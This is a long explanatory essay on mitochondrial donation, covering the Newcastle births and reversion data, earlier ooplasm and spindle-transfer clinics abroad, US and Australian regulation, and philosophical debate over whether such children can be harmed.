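In *Mitochondrial Donation and Preimplantation Genetic Testing for mtDNA Disease*, the published version of the laboratory paper, Hyslop, Aushev and colleagues (2025) report that the level of the harmful variant was 95 to 100 per cent lower in six newborns, and 77 to 88 per cent lower in two, than in the emptied eggs. The boy with 16 per cent in his blood had about three quarters less than his mother's emptied egg, which had 68 per cent.

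In the families with heart disease, children who would almost certainly have inherited the variant inherited only a small share of it after pronuclear transfer. One mother, quoted by Newcastle Hospitals, had lost her first son at seven months, a brother in his twenties and a grandmother in her forties before anyone found the cause. Her second son was nearly one when the papers were published.

The benefit is harder to see in the five children from families with Leber hereditary optic neuropathy. Poulton puts the chance of going blind at about 20 per cent for a boy who inherits the variant and 4 per cent for a girl. Two of these children are boys and three are girls, so without the procedure one would have expected about half a case of blindness among them (2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.52). If all five keep their sight into middle age, that will be weak evidence that the treatment worked, and the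 measurements of mtDNA are much better evidence. Poulton also mentions that such families could instead use PGT to choose female embryos. This would cut the risk of blindness to about a fifth, but the daughters could pass the variant on.

No child was born to the seven patients who had the m.3243A>G or m.8344A>G variants. m.3243A>G was the most common variant in the programme, and most women who carried it had PGT. The eight births involve only four of the many harmful variants, and nobody knows how children with the others would fare.

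### Carryover and reversion

The transfer can carry over some of the mother's mtDNA in the cytoplasm around the pronuclei, and the embryologist can partly control the amount by taking less cytoplasm. The Newcastle team scored the carryover by eye and also sequenced 62 embryos that were unsuitable for treatment. The mother's mtDNA made up between 0 and 3.9 per cent of the mtDNA in these embryos, with an average of 1.2 per cent. Embryos with higher carryover scores tended to contain more of it.

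The children do not follow this pattern. The twins' embryo had the highest carryover score of any that led to a birth, but their blood had no detectable variant. The girl with 12 per cent came from an embryo with the lowest score, and none of the 24 tested embryos with that score exceeded 1.6 per cent. For the boy with 16 per cent, none of the 24 tested embryos with the same score as his exceeded 2.8 per cent. If these two children began within the same range as the tested embryos, the share of their mothers' mtDNA rose more than sevenfold in the girl and nearly sixfold in the boy. The HFEA's panel could not rule out this kind of increase, known as reversion.

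Two explanations for the increase in the mother's mtDNA are plausible. Her mtDNA may copy itself faster than the donor's. Or the mitochondria carried over in the transfer may be unevenly distributed as the embryo divides, so that the few cells that form the fetus receive more than their share. The UK's ban on testing these embryos prevented the team from seeing when the increase occurred. Nuno Costa-Borges, a Barcelona embryologist who ran a trial of maternal spindle transfer, told Science Media Centre Spain that in his trial the increase occurred between the blastocyst stage and about the fifteenth week of pregnancy. A prenatal test could detect an increase that happens that early. Newcastle's patients could have had one, but none chose to.

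Experts count the cases of reversion differently. Bert Smeets, a geneticist at Maastricht who advises the HFEA on applications, counted two. Dagan Wells, a reproductive geneticist at Oxford, counted three, including the girl with 5 per cent, and estimated from this and earlier studies that reversion might affect up to a third of embryos. Mary Herbert, who led the laboratory work, said the levels were "higher than we would have expected", according to Scientific American's *Eight Healthy Children Born Using Three-Person IVF Technique*.

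No child came near the 80 per cent that the team regards as the threshold for disease with these variants. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. The twins are identical and so come from one embryo, which leaves seven independent cases. If a quarter of all embryos reverted to dangerous levels, the chance that none of seven would do so is 0.75 to the seventh power, or about 13 per cent. The results therefore make frequent failure unlikely but do not rule out a rate that would matter to parents. The Greek trial of maternal spindle transfer has already produced a baby with 40 to 60 per cent of the mother's mtDNA. David Clancy, who studies ageing at Lancaster University, concluded that if reversion does not depend on the embryologist's skill, a child with a harmful level will sooner or later be born.

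### Why blood may not represent the heart or brain

Blood and urine are easy to collect from a baby, but mitochondrial disease mostly affects the heart, muscles, eyes and brain, which nobody would biopsy in a healthy infant. The share of faulty mtDNA can differ greatly between one person's tissues. The mother of the boy with 16 per cent had 36 per cent in her blood, 79 per cent in her urine and 94 per cent in her muscle. Poulton mentioned another woman with the same variant who had symptoms although her level was only 11 per cent in blood; it was 81 per cent in muscle.

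That woman's case is consistent with the 80 per cent threshold, because the level in her muscle was just above it. Her case does show that the threshold applies to the tissue that falls ill, and that comparing it with a blood sample can mislead. The boy's urine result is somewhat reassuring, because the level was only four points higher than in his blood, whereas his mother's was 43 points higher. His tissues may have had fairly similar levels at birth, and these could diverge as he grows. Clancy added that cells that need a lot of energy, such as neurons, may be harmed at lower levels than other cells.

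The level of the variant can also fall with time. The girl with 5 per cent in her blood had no detectable level there by 18 months. However, Heidi Mertes, an ethicist at Ghent University, said that preliminary research suggests that levels stay stable after birth. A falling level in blood could mean only that blood cells with the variant are being replaced, while cells that rarely divide keep theirs.

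### The children who became ill

Five of the eight children had no medical problems. One had a urinary infection that antibiotics cured. Two had rarer conditions.

The most serious case began with the mother, who carries the m.4300A>G variant and already had a thickened heart muscle. She developed an abnormal heart rhythm while preparing for embryo transfer. During pregnancy, her triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, reached 77 millimoles per litre, when the normal maximum is 1.9. A strict low-fat diet brought them down, and the problem disappeared within a week of the birth. Extensive tests did not find the cause, and McFarland and colleagues knew of no other case linked to an mtDNA variant.

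Her breastfed daughter had prolonged jaundice, a fatty liver and triglycerides of 7.5, more than six times the normal limit. These cleared up over three months on a lower-fat diet. A heart scan at about four months showed an enlarged left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, although the baby seemed well. Cardiologists found an abnormally fast rhythm and an electrical fault known as the Wolff-Parkinson-White pattern, in which part of the heart receives its signal too early. Two independent specialists concluded that the fast rhythm had enlarged the ventricle. Medicines restored its size and function, and doctors were slowly reducing the dose when the paper appeared. Sequencing the child's genome revealed no inherited cause.

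This case troubled outside experts most because the mother's variant is known to damage the heart. However, the variant usually causes progressive thickening of the heart muscle rather than a rhythm disorder, and the girl's blood and urine contained little of it. The team concluded that the variant was probably not responsible for her rhythm disorder. Poulton thought this uncertain, and it will remain so without a sample of heart tissue.

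At seven months, a different child began to have brief startles in which her head and neck bent forward and her eyes blinked. Doctors diagnosed myoclonic epilepsy of infancy, a rare condition that occurs in otherwise healthy children and usually goes away. The startles stopped without treatment after three months. The standard test detected no variant in her blood, so reversion is an unlikely cause unless her brain differs greatly from her blood.

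### Why eight children cannot show the cause

The procedure might have contributed to these illnesses even if the mothers' variants did not. McFarland and colleagues listed three other possible explanations for ill health in such children. Ordinary IVF is associated with more birth defects, especially of the heart. Some mtDNA variants make complications of pregnancy more likely, and these can harm a child whose own mitochondria are healthy. High blood fats or diabetes in the mother early in pregnancy also raise the risk of heart defects. One child born after PGT, whose mother had diabetes in pregnancy, also had a heart defect.

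Separating these causes would require a group of children who differed from the eight only in not having had pronuclear transfer, and no such group exists. The PGT children come closest, but the clinic does not routinely follow them up, and it has heteroplasmy results for only 10 of the 18. After the heart case, the team arranged a cardiology review at three to six months for every child born after pronuclear transfer. This is good care, but it will also detect mild heart problems that nobody looks for in other children.

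One affected child among eight is only weak evidence that pronuclear transfer is harmful, because a single case would not be surprising even if the procedure were harmless. At the Nordic rate for assisted conception, 18 heart defects per 1,000 children, the chance of at least one among eight children is about 13 per cent. If pronuclear transfer doubled the rate, the chance would be about 25 per cent. An abnormal rhythm is not a structural defect, but the arithmetic would be similar for any problem that is roughly as common.

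Newcastle Hospitals gave a reason to doubt that the procedure was causing harm, which was that any harm would be expected to affect the children in much the same way. Smeets disagreed, because the operation varies from one attempt to the next and the donors differ. His argument is stronger. In Newcastle's own series, many embryos died soon after implanting, while others became healthy babies. Many known causes of harm also affect only some of those exposed. If freezing embryos raises the risk of childhood cancer, for example, it harms only a few children per thousand.

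The donor's mtDNA and the parents' nuclear DNA have to work together to produce energy, and a mismatch between them could cause harm that does not appear in infancy. Hyslop and colleagues cite experiments in which mice with mismatched combinations performed worse physically or mentally, and others in which they had a better metabolism and lived longer. People of mixed ancestry commonly have such combinations without apparent ill effects. Another concern is having two kinds of mtDNA in the same cell, as the three children with detectable carryover do. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (刘, 2026), a Chinese account of an investigation by *Nature*, describes mice with mixed mtDNA that looked healthy at birth but developed heart disease, high blood pressure and muscle wasting as young adults. Nobody knows whether the finding applies to people. *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases*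 reports no detectable adverse effects in long-term follow-up of monkeys, which is somewhat reassuring, but those monkeys were born after maternal spindle transfer rather than pronuclear transfer.

### Follow-up to the age of five

The clinic offers close monitoring from pregnancy onwards, including the heart review in infancy, an assessment at 18 months and a review at five years. Only two of the eight children had had the 18-month assessment when the papers appeared. One was the girl with the heart condition, who scored within the normal range on a standard test of infant development and had normal hearing and vision. The other child's results were also normal. For the remaining six, "normal developmental progress" means they were reaching the usual milestones for their age.

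Reports disagree about the age of the oldest child. McFarland and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their manuscript that the oldest was five, and Thorburn repeated it. Scientific American gave the oldest as just over two and the youngest as under five months, and Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* gives nearly the same range. The published abstract no longer states an age. The oldest was almost certainly about two, which fits the first news of births in 2023 and Smeets' remark that only one child seemed to be older than 18 months. A five-year-old would have provided far more evidence about health in childhood than anyone had.

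A review at age five is too early to show whether a child will develop Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, and the mice with mixed mtDNA also became ill only as they matured. Two of the three children with detectable levels of the variant are girls, who could pass it on. The proportion of mtDNA with the variant can change sharply between generations, so a woman with 12 per cent in her blood might have eggs with much more. Prenatal or embryo testing could help her avoid having a sick child, but only if she knew she needed it.

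Catherine Mills, a bioethicist at Monash University who works on Australia's mitochondrial donation programme, argued at a public meeting in October 2025 that ongoing monitoring of the children is ethical only if it avoids excessive medical intervention, as reported in BioNews' *mitochondrial donation does it work what next*. A blood sample every few years and access to ordinary medical records might be enough to detect a rising level of mutated mitochondrial DNA or a pattern of illness. Repeated heart scans and intelligence tests would find more, but they would place a greater burden on children who feel well.

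### Reports since July 2025

No new births have been announced. Speakers at the October 2025 meeting still referred to eight children, as did the Chinese report in August 2026. The pregnancy that was ongoing when the papers came out must have ended by the spring of 2026, but neither account gives its outcome. The oldest child will reach the five-year review in about 2028.

Costa-Borges and Wells (2026), in *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies*, write that recent data still give reason to question how reliably either method prevents disease. Their view deserves weight because they have themselves studied reversion in children, although Costa-Borges runs a company that develops the rival method.

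More births would settle some of these doubts, but they are happening slowly. The eight children were born over roughly two years, and at about four a year it would take 25 years to reach a hundred. In 2015 the Newcastle group estimated that as many as 150 children a year might be born in the UK if every eligible woman chose the procedure. Evidence about mitochondrial donation in people will depend partly on clinics abroad for a long time.

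## Mitochondrial replacement outside the UK licensing system

American doctors were producing children with mitochondria from two women twenty years before Newcastle received its licence. In 1997 the embryologist Jacques Cohen and colleagues at Saint Barnabas, a medical centre in New Jersey, announced the first birth after ooplasm transfer. An embryologist injects some of the cytoplasm (or ooplasm) of a donor's egg into an infertile woman's egg. This adds the donor's mitochondria to the woman's own, whereas mitochondrial donation replaces nearly all of hers. The aim at Saint Barnabas was to treat infertility, not to prevent disease. The patients' embryos had repeatedly failed to implant, and Cohen's group believed that cytoplasm from a younger egg could restore normal growth.

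### Ooplasm transfer and what the parents reported

*Ooplasmic Transfer Technology*, a short history of the method, describes the treatment that led to the first birth. The embryologists loaded a needle with one sperm and a little cytoplasm from a 27-year-old donor's eggs, and injected both into one of the patient's eggs. They treated fourteen eggs this way and injected six others with sperm alone. Nine of the fourteen fertilised, eight divided, and doctors transferred four embryos, one of which became a girl. The idea came from animal work, including a 1982 experiment that used cytoplasm from one strain of mouse to help the embryos of another grow past the two-cell stage.

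Several biologists objected that a child might inherit mtDNA from both women, and that a daughter could pass the mixture on. Cohen had reported that the mother's mtDNA had displaced the donor's by the sixteenth week of pregnancy, but *Mitochondria in human offspring derived from ooplasmic transplantation* (2001) documented donor mtDNA in the blood of two one-year-olds. The paper called this the first "human germline genetic modification resulting in normal healthy children", and counted nearly 30 babies born worldwide after the procedure.

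In the same year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to six clinics, threatening legal action. It argued that a genetically manipulated embryo is a biological product, like those it already regulated, so clinics needed its approval. Saint Barnabas stopped, but some other clinics disputed the FDA's authority and carried on. *18 Years Later*, a critical article from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, adds that no clinic applied for approval at the time and nobody set up a formal study of the children. The FDA had recommended a follow-up study, but Saint Barnabas took twelve years to begin one, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge.

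*A limited survey-based uncontrolled follow-up study of children born after ooplasmic transplantation* (Chen, Pascale and colleagues, 2016) reports that the clinic treated 33 women and that thirteen couples had 17 babies. Twelve of the couples filled in a questionnaire and described healthy teenagers with good to excellent grades. Two of the teenagers had mild asthma, one had chronic migraines, and one boy had received a borderline diagnosis of a developmental disorder at 18 months but showed no later symptoms. The thirteenth couple, who had quadruplets, refused repeated requests to take part. According to Medical Xpress (2016), doctors knew only that all four children were alive and in high school.

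The answers therefore cover thirteen children conceived by ooplasm transfer. If the method had made one child in ten seriously ill, the chance that all thirteen would escape is 0.9 to the thirteenth power, or about 25 per cent. Nobody examined the children or tested their blood for the survey, and the missing quadruplets make up nearly a quarter of the total. Chen and colleagues warned of a "high risk of bias" and said a better study might be impossible because parents may refuse medical tests for children who do not know how they were conceived. One couple had told their child about the egg donor, one planned to, six had not decided, and four did not intend to.

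### A birth in Mexico and a trial in Kyiv

In 2016 John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, announced the birth of a boy after maternal spindle transfer performed in Mexico. The mother had no symptoms but carried a variant that causes Leigh syndrome, a brain disease that is often fatal in childhood. According to the review *Three-parent babies*, she had lost two children to it and had four miscarriages. A woman with this history might well have qualified for treatment in Newcastle. Zhang's team reconstructed five eggs and obtained one embryo with normal chromosomes. *Mitochondrial function in development and disease* reports that the harmful variant made up between 2.36 and 9.23 per cent of the mtDNA in the boy's tissues.

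Zhang then began offering the method to women who had no mitochondrial disease. Symons, in *New York doctor told to stop marketing 3-person IVF technique*, reported that the clinic's website promised to reverse the effects of age on eggs, and that treatment in Guadalajara cost about $80,000. In August 2017, the FDA sent Zhang a letter telling him to stop advertising the method, according to RAPS (2017), a society for regulatory professionals.

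Zhang's company, Darwin Life, started a trial with the Nadiya clinic in Kyiv. *Clinical trial for the treatment of infertility due to poor oocyte quality* (2019), its entry in the ISRCTN trial register, explains how a patient elsewhere could take part. She takes ordinary IVF drugs, and staff collect and freeze her eggs. They export the eggs and her partner's sperm to Kyiv, where the FDA has no authority. Embryologists there carry out the transfer, which is the only experimental step in the laboratory.

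The Kyiv protocol allowed five techniques, including polar body transfer, which UK law excludes. For women of 41 and over, it planned two successive transfers. Embryologists would move the nucleus of an immature egg into a donor egg, let it ripen there, and then move the chromosomes into a second donor egg. According to the entry, the long-term effects of the chemicals involved, and of mixed mtDNA in the embryo, are largely unknown. The plan includes check-ups every year until the age of seven and every two years until 18, well beyond the five-year review in Newcastle.

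According to the register entry, enrolment began in January 2018, the ethics commission approved the trial in December 2018, and the trial was registered in September 2019. If those dates are right, the clinic recruited patients for almost a year without the approval it lists. The register gives no results for the trial. In October 2019, however, doctors from a Ukrainian clinic told a meeting in Philadelphia that the procedure did not improve the chance of a baby for women aged 37 and older, according to Mullin (2019), in *Controversial '3-Parent Baby' Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women*.

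### Twenty-five women in Athens

The best evidence on infertility comes from Greece. According to BioNews' *Birth expected in mitochondrial donation for infertility trial*, Embryotools, the Barcelona company that Nuno Costa-Borges co-founded, worked with a clinic in Athens because Spanish law does not permit maternal spindle transfer. ISRCTN's *Spindle transfer for the treatment of infertility problems* (2018) lists approvals from the Greek National Authority of Assisted Reproduction and the hospital's review board, both granted before the first patient enrolled.

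The team enrolled 25 women under 40 who had poor egg quality, 3 to 11 failed IVF attempts each, and no previous pregnancy. Embryotools' *The world's first clinical trial of Maternal Spindle Transfer technique* (2023) gives a total of 159 earlier attempts. Most of the laboratory figures below come from Remembryo's *Pilot study shows improved IVF outcomes after spindle transfer*, a summary by a former embryologist.

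| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Treatment cycles | 28 |
| Eggs that went through spindle transfer | 122 |
| Eggs that survived it | 112 |
| Eggs that fertilised | 85 |
| Good-quality blastocysts | 53 |
| Blastocysts with normal chromosomes | 24 |
| Embryo transfers to the womb | 19 |
| Clinical pregnancies | 7 |
| Children born | 6 |

That is one child for every 4.7 cycles, among women who had never been pregnant. The contrast with 159 failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose couples who had always failed. Suppose each woman had a one-in-ten chance of success in an ordinary cycle. About half of such women would fail six times in a row by chance, and 28 further cycles would produce six or more births 5 to 6 per cent of the time. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a control group would have ruled it out, and would also have shown whether the care in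 Athens was better than the women had received before.

The closest thing to a control came from one couple with 16 mature eggs. The embryologists used spindle transfer on nine and fertilised the other seven without it. The nine produced four good blastocysts and the seven produced none. If the transfer made no difference, all four would still have come from the spindle-transfer group about 7 per cent of the time. Embryotools itself called for larger randomised trials before anyone judged the technique's value.

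The six children developed normally up to the age of one or two. Five had almost no mtDNA from their mothers. The sixth came from an embryo with 0.8 per cent maternal mtDNA, but at birth the share was between 36 and 51 per cent, depending on the tissue, and it was about as high six months later. Other published figures for this child range from 30 to 60 per cent. The mother had no mitochondrial disease, so the reversion was not known to threaten the child, but a similar reversion could be dangerous for the child of a woman who carries a harmful variant. Callaway (2025) quotes Dagan Wells, who worked on the trial, as saying that two of seven children from Greece had carried-over mitochondria.

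Unlike the Newcastle team, the researchers in Athens could test their embryos, so they knew that the increase came later. The organisers have since moved the trial's end date from 2020 to 2038, which would let them follow the children to adulthood.

Patients in Athens and Kyiv read that reviews for the HFEA had found no reason to think the technique unsafe. The HFEA's panel had reached that view only for a defined group of women with mitochondrial disease, who would otherwise often have had a sick child. The child of an infertile woman without mitochondrial disease would face any risks of the transfer without being spared a disease. The children in Athens existed because their parents wanted a genetic link that donor eggs could not provide.

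### Clinics that sell the procedure

In July 2026 *Nature* published an investigation of clinics that sell mitochondrial donation as a way to "rejuvenate" older women's eggs. BioNews reports that the investigation found advertisements from the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine, at more than £5,000 per embryo transfer. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in 2025 also mentioned a clinic in North Cyprus. *Nature* found no high-quality studies to justify the treatment, and Costa-Borges, whose trial is the best evidence the clinics could cite, cautioned that the trial was small and had no control arm.

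Even taken at face value, the Greek trial's results do not support marketing the technique to older women. The trial excluded women over 40 and selected patients for repeated IVF failure with poor-quality eggs rather than for age. The only reported results for older women came from Ukraine and were negative. Many eggs from women in their forties have the wrong number of chromosomes, and mitochondrial donation moves those chromosomes into the new egg unchanged. The Kyiv protocol tried to avoid this problem by starting with immature eggs, before the errors that arise during ripening.

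Some patients do not realise how new the procedure is. Tracey Sainsbury, a UK fertility counsellor, told BioNews that more patients were asking for counselling on the assumption that it was "something similar to ICSI". ICSI also began as a bold laboratory manipulation and is now routine, but the Brussels clinic that introduced it followed up the children from the start and collected data on thousands of them. No comparable record exists for the clinics that *Nature* investigated.

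### Three legal responses

**The United States** has stopped the research without passing a law specifically about mitochondrial donation. Since December 2015, Congress has used the annual law that funds the FDA to bar the agency from accepting applications for trials (FDA, *Advisory on Legal Restrictions on the Use of Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques*). In the House version for 2027, the clause covers research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo with a heritable genetic change (FDA Law Blog, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). The House passed that bill on 4 June 2026 (Heller 2026, *House OKs Agriculture spending bill with 'modest' cuts*).

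The clause sets no standard of evidence that a clinic could try to meet. The National Academies committee concluded in 2016 that carefully limited trials could be ethical, but the FDA could not consider an application on those terms. The agency can still act against clinics that break the rules, as it did over Zhang's advertisements, but it cannot review a better proposal from a clinic.

**Australia** followed the UK more closely. On 30 March 2022, it became the second country to legalise mitochondrial donation, for families with mitochondrial disease (Allen, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023, *The Parliamentary Inquiry into Mitochondrial Donation Law Reform (Maeve's Law) Bill 2021*). Of 56 submissions to the Senate's inquiry, 39 supported the bill. Some opponents feared that it would lead to the technique being used to treat infertility, which has so far happened mostly in countries that never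 passed such a law.

Australia's law first allows research and a single trial, called mitoHOPE and run by Monash University. Routine treatment would come in a second stage, which cannot start until states or territories pass their own laws, according to the law firm Page Provan. The trial needs three licences, first for laboratory training, then for training towards the trial, and finally for the trial itself. Monash Lens' *From advocacy to action* explains that the licensing committee must then approve each participant.

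More than four years after the vote, nobody in Australia has had the treatment. The committee granted the first licence in November 2025, and embryologists are practising spindle transfer on donated eggs in a laboratory led by Mary Herbert, formerly of the Newcastle team. In its *June 2026 update* (2026), Monash University expected the application for the second licence to go to ethics review in August. The team had hoped to start the trial in late 2026, according to Monash's *July 2025 update* (2025), but by August 2026 the university expected the first participants in the second half of 2027.

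In some countries, a clinic may need no permission specific to mitochondrial replacement. A 2026 review, *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA*, describes Mexico and Greece together as places where it is "allowed or unregulated", but the two differ in practice. The Greek authority approved a trial with a fixed number of patients, for a purpose that the UK and Australia exclude, and obtained evidence that neither country had. In a country without a special law, what happens seems to depend largely on who runs the clinic.

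### The argument for lifting the American bar

In *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, the legal scholar Kerry Macintosh (2026) argues that the American position harms the people it is meant to protect. She reads recent studies as showing that the technique can help women with poor eggs have healthy children. The spending clause rules out a trial in the United States, so some of these women will go abroad. Congress might respond by making the treatment a crime, at home or abroad. Macintosh expects that some couples would go anyway, that some parents would go to prison, and that their children would grow up stigmatised as "unworthy to exist". She wants Congress to reject a ban, drop the clause and let the FDA receive applications.

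The first step of Macintosh's argument claims too much. Six births without a control group justify a proper trial, and the Ukrainian results suggest that the technique would not help older women, who may want it most. But her conclusion needs only the weaker claim that the technique might work, because she is asking for trials, not general access. Her point about stigma has some support from Saint Barnabas. Most of those parents had not told their children about the donor, even though they had broken no law. Parents who had committed a crime would have a much stronger reason for secrecy.

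A defender of the clause can reply that every child conceived in an American trial would bear unknown risks so that infertile adults could have a genetic child, when donor eggs would give them a child without those risks. But couples who cannot have the procedure in the United States can go abroad, to clinics that may keep no public count of attempts, failures or births. If one of those children falls ill at ten, the family's doctor may not know about the donor's mitochondria, and nobody will learn anything from the case. A ban that prevented most of these births could still be justified on safety grounds, but one that merely moved them abroad would leave similar risks and lose the evidence a trial would have collected.

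That argument supports supervised trials, not the clinics that advertise today. It also does not require a country to run a trial for every purpose a foreign clinic sells. A regulator could reasonably allow a trial for women under 40 with repeated failures, refuse one for women over 40 until there was better laboratory evidence, and require enough funding in advance to follow the children for decades.

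### What a national licence can control

A licence gives a regulator power over clinics in its own territory. Because the HFEA approves each patient by name, it can also check the number of births against a list of women. This is why the Newcastle results could include the women who never had an embryo as well as the eight children. A clinic that advertises from the Bahamas can announce only its successes.

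The HFEA cannot stop a woman in the UK from travelling abroad for mitochondrial replacement. It might refuse to let her export frozen eggs, but she could have eggs collected abroad instead. It also cannot control how foreign clinics use its findings, as patient information in Athens and Kyiv showed.

A woman who becomes pregnant through treatment abroad usually comes home, and her child will see local doctors. A health service could offer these families the same early checks that Newcastle offers its own, and a confidential entry in a register, with no penalty for having gone abroad. This would not show how many attempts failed, but it would find some of the children while they are young. It depends on parents coming forward, and the parents of the Saint Barnabas quadruplets would not answer a questionnaire even from the doctors who had helped them conceive.

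## Whether a child harmed by the procedure that created it has been wronged

Suppose a teenager born after mitochondrial donation falls ill, and doctors trace the illness to the procedure. He might ask whether the people who created him owed him something better. They could reply that they have not made him worse off, because his life is worth living and he would never have existed without the procedure. The strength of this reply depends on which step of the procedure harmed him, and perhaps on which of the two techniques the clinic used.

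### Changing an embryo or choosing a child

Wrigley, Wilkinson and Appleby (2015), in *Mitochondrial Replacement*, begin with what Parfit called the Origin View, that a person could have grown only from the particular egg and sperm that they did grow from. Pronuclear transfer comes after fertilisation, when the egg and sperm have already joined, so it can change the health of a particular future child. Maternal spindle transfer comes before fertilisation and takes time, so a different sperm will almost certainly fertilise the egg than would have without the transfer. The choice to operate therefore helps to determine which child comes to exist. Wrigley and colleagues allow one exception, in which a clinic picks a single sperm beforehand and would use it with or without the transfer, but no clinic has a medical reason to do this.

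Wrigley and colleagues imagine a couple whose children would almost certainly inherit a mitochondrial disease. If the couple turn down spindle transfer and conceive at home, they have Child A, who is ill. If they accept it, they have a different child, Child B, who is healthy. Child A cannot say that her parents made her worse off, because she would not have existed if they had accepted. But if the couple turn down pronuclear transfer, Child A is born ill when she could have been born healthy, and she can rightly say that her parents harmed her. Wrigley and colleagues compare this to refusing a medicine that a fetus needs. They conclude that, if the two techniques are equally safe and effective, parents have a stronger obligation to accept pronuclear transfer than spindle transfer, and clinics have a stronger obligation to provide it.

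By the same reasoning, a child injured during pronuclear transfer would have a complaint against the clinic, but a child injured during spindle transfer would have none, as long as the child's life was worth living. If the mother of the Athens child with reversion had carried a harmful variant and the child had become ill, the child could not have said that spindle transfer had made things worse.

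### Decisions made before the embryo exists

The decision to use pronuclear transfer determines which child a couple will have. Palacios-González (2017), in *Are there moral differences between maternal spindle transfer and pronuclear transfer?*, points out that the woman must first have her eggs collected, while her partner provides a sperm sample. The egg and sperm that meet would almost certainly never have met if the couple had decided against the procedure. A sick child conceived at home therefore could not have been conceived at the clinic instead.

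Stephen Wilkinson, one of the three who made the original argument, later conceded much of this. In *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity* (2017), Scott and Wilkinson grant that deciding to use pronuclear transfer can change who is born, and that this may be true of every form of mitochondrial donation if one considers the couple's choice and not only the technique.

The objection defeats the claim that parents harm a child by declining pronuclear transfer, but Palacios-González thinks the operation itself can still do harm. For example, the operation could go badly on the embryo of a woman with a mild mtDNA disease, leaving enough faulty mtDNA to cause the disease anyway and also causing lifelong pain. Without the operation, the same embryo would have become a person with a mild disease and no pain, so the operation would have made that person worse off.

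Palacios-González adds an exception for cases where the woman has irrevocably decided to destroy any embryo that does not go through the transfer. The embryo's only alternative was then death, so even a very bad operation did not leave the resulting person worse off. This resembles what clinics do. Newcastle fertilises a patient's eggs in order to move their pronuclei, and it would be very unlikely to place an untreated embryo in her womb. If the exception holds, a clinic could protect itself against complaints by resolving to discard every untreated embryo.

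In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of embryos in China that became twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. The girls may owe their existence to the experiment, even though the embryos existed before the editing and it seems that they could have been born without it. Alonso and Savulescu (2021), in *He Jiankui´s gene‐editing experiment and the non‐identity problem*, note that the parents could not afford IVF, and that He Jiankui paid for it only as part of the experiment. Alonso and Savulescu accept for the sake of argument that the girls would not exist without the experiment, but they do not think this kind of dependence justifies every edit. If a deaf couple asked for IVF in order to edit a hearing embryo and make it deaf, doctors could refuse, although the embryo would not exist without the plan.

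A better test is based on what the people involved could have done, as well as what they would have done. Melinda Roberts, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, asks whether they had an alternative in practice that would have made the same person better off. An embryologist who carelessly takes too much cytoplasm with the pronuclei could have taken less, so a child who falls ill as a result has grounds for complaint, whatever the clinic planned to do with untreated embryos.

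Roberts's test also removes an odd difference between the two techniques. On the strict version, the same careless movement harms a child in pronuclear transfer but probably harms nobody in spindle transfer, because a more careful embryologist would have taken a little longer and picked up a different sperm. Carelessness does not seem worse just because the sperm is already inside the egg. On Roberts's test, both children have a complaint, because the embryologist could have worked carefully and then injected the same sperm.

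### Whether the Origin View is true

The dispute assumes that a person's identity depends on the particular egg and sperm they came from. Kahn (2025) argues in *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* that philosophers have rarely defended this assumption at length. Its appeal comes from the idea that people could not have had a different origin. But if the causes of someone's origin determine who they are, then for a child conceived by ICSI those causes include the syringe, and nobody thinks that a different syringe would have produced a different person. Defenders may answer that any syringe could have done the same job, but Kahn replies that a critic can say the same of the egg and sperm.

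The argument shows that the assumption needs a better defence, but the opposite view is still hard to believe. If Wilma had taken her pills for two months and had a sighted son, few people would accept that he was the same person as Pebbles, the blind daughter in the original story.

Other philosophers locate a person's origin elsewhere. In *Do Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques Affect Qualitative or Numerical Identity?* (2016), Matthew Liao asks whether the techniques alter an existing individual or create a new one. As Palacios-González explains Liao's view, a fertilised egg is an organism that lasts only while it can regulate its own life processes, which requires both a nucleus and mitochondria. Pronuclear transfer removes the nucleus, so it ends one organism and creates another. On this view, neither technique can harm the child it produces.

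Tim Lewens concludes in *The fragility of origin essentialism* that nobody has yet given a good ethical reason to distinguish the two techniques, and he warns against basing practical decisions on uncertain theories of what makes an embryo the same embryo. This seems right for a regulator. The evidence on carryover, reversion and failed pregnancies is limited, but it is a much firmer basis for choosing a technique than any such theory. Wrigley and colleagues made their preference depend on equal safety, which they called "a big 'if'".

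### Whether Zhang saved a life

When asked why he had carried out spindle transfer in Mexico, John Zhang answered, "To save lives is the ethical thing to do". But if Zhang had refused to treat the mother, a carrier of Leigh syndrome, her son would not have died of the disease, because he would never have existed. Wrigley and colleagues argue that spindle transfer selects a child rather than curing one. Zhang's claim to be saving lives would have been no stronger if he had used pronuclear transfer, because the couple's decision to seek treatment would still have determined which egg and sperm met.

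Tina Rulli argues in *The Mitochondrial Replacement ‘Therapy’ Myth* (2017) that neither technique should be called a treatment, because neither treats a child who is already coming into existence. In later work, Rulli proposed that something counts as a treatment or cure only if some person would suffer more or die earlier without it. Mitochondrial donation fails this test because the parents need not conceive at all.

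Owen Schaefer replied in *Can reproductive genetic manipulation save lives?* that the test is too strict. Women take folic acid before and during pregnancy to prevent defects of the brain and spine in the child. They could also have chosen not to have a child, yet nobody objects to the statement that folic acid saves lives. Schaefer proposes looking at a whole population instead and asking whether fewer people die young when the technique is available. The answer depends on what couples would do without it:

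- If they would adopt or remain childless, the technique saves nobody.
- If they would use a donor's egg, it probably saves nobody and may add risk.
- If they would conceive naturally and have a sick child, it reduces early deaths.

There is little evidence about how many couples belong to the third group. Schaefer cites an American survey in which 90 per cent of carriers said they would be interested in mitochondrial donation, but it asked only 21 people and did not ask what they would do otherwise. Zhang's patient had kept trying through four miscarriages and the deaths of two children, which suggests that she might have tried again. Zhang could therefore fairly claim to have helped a woman have a healthy child when she might otherwise have had another sick one, but not to have rescued anybody.

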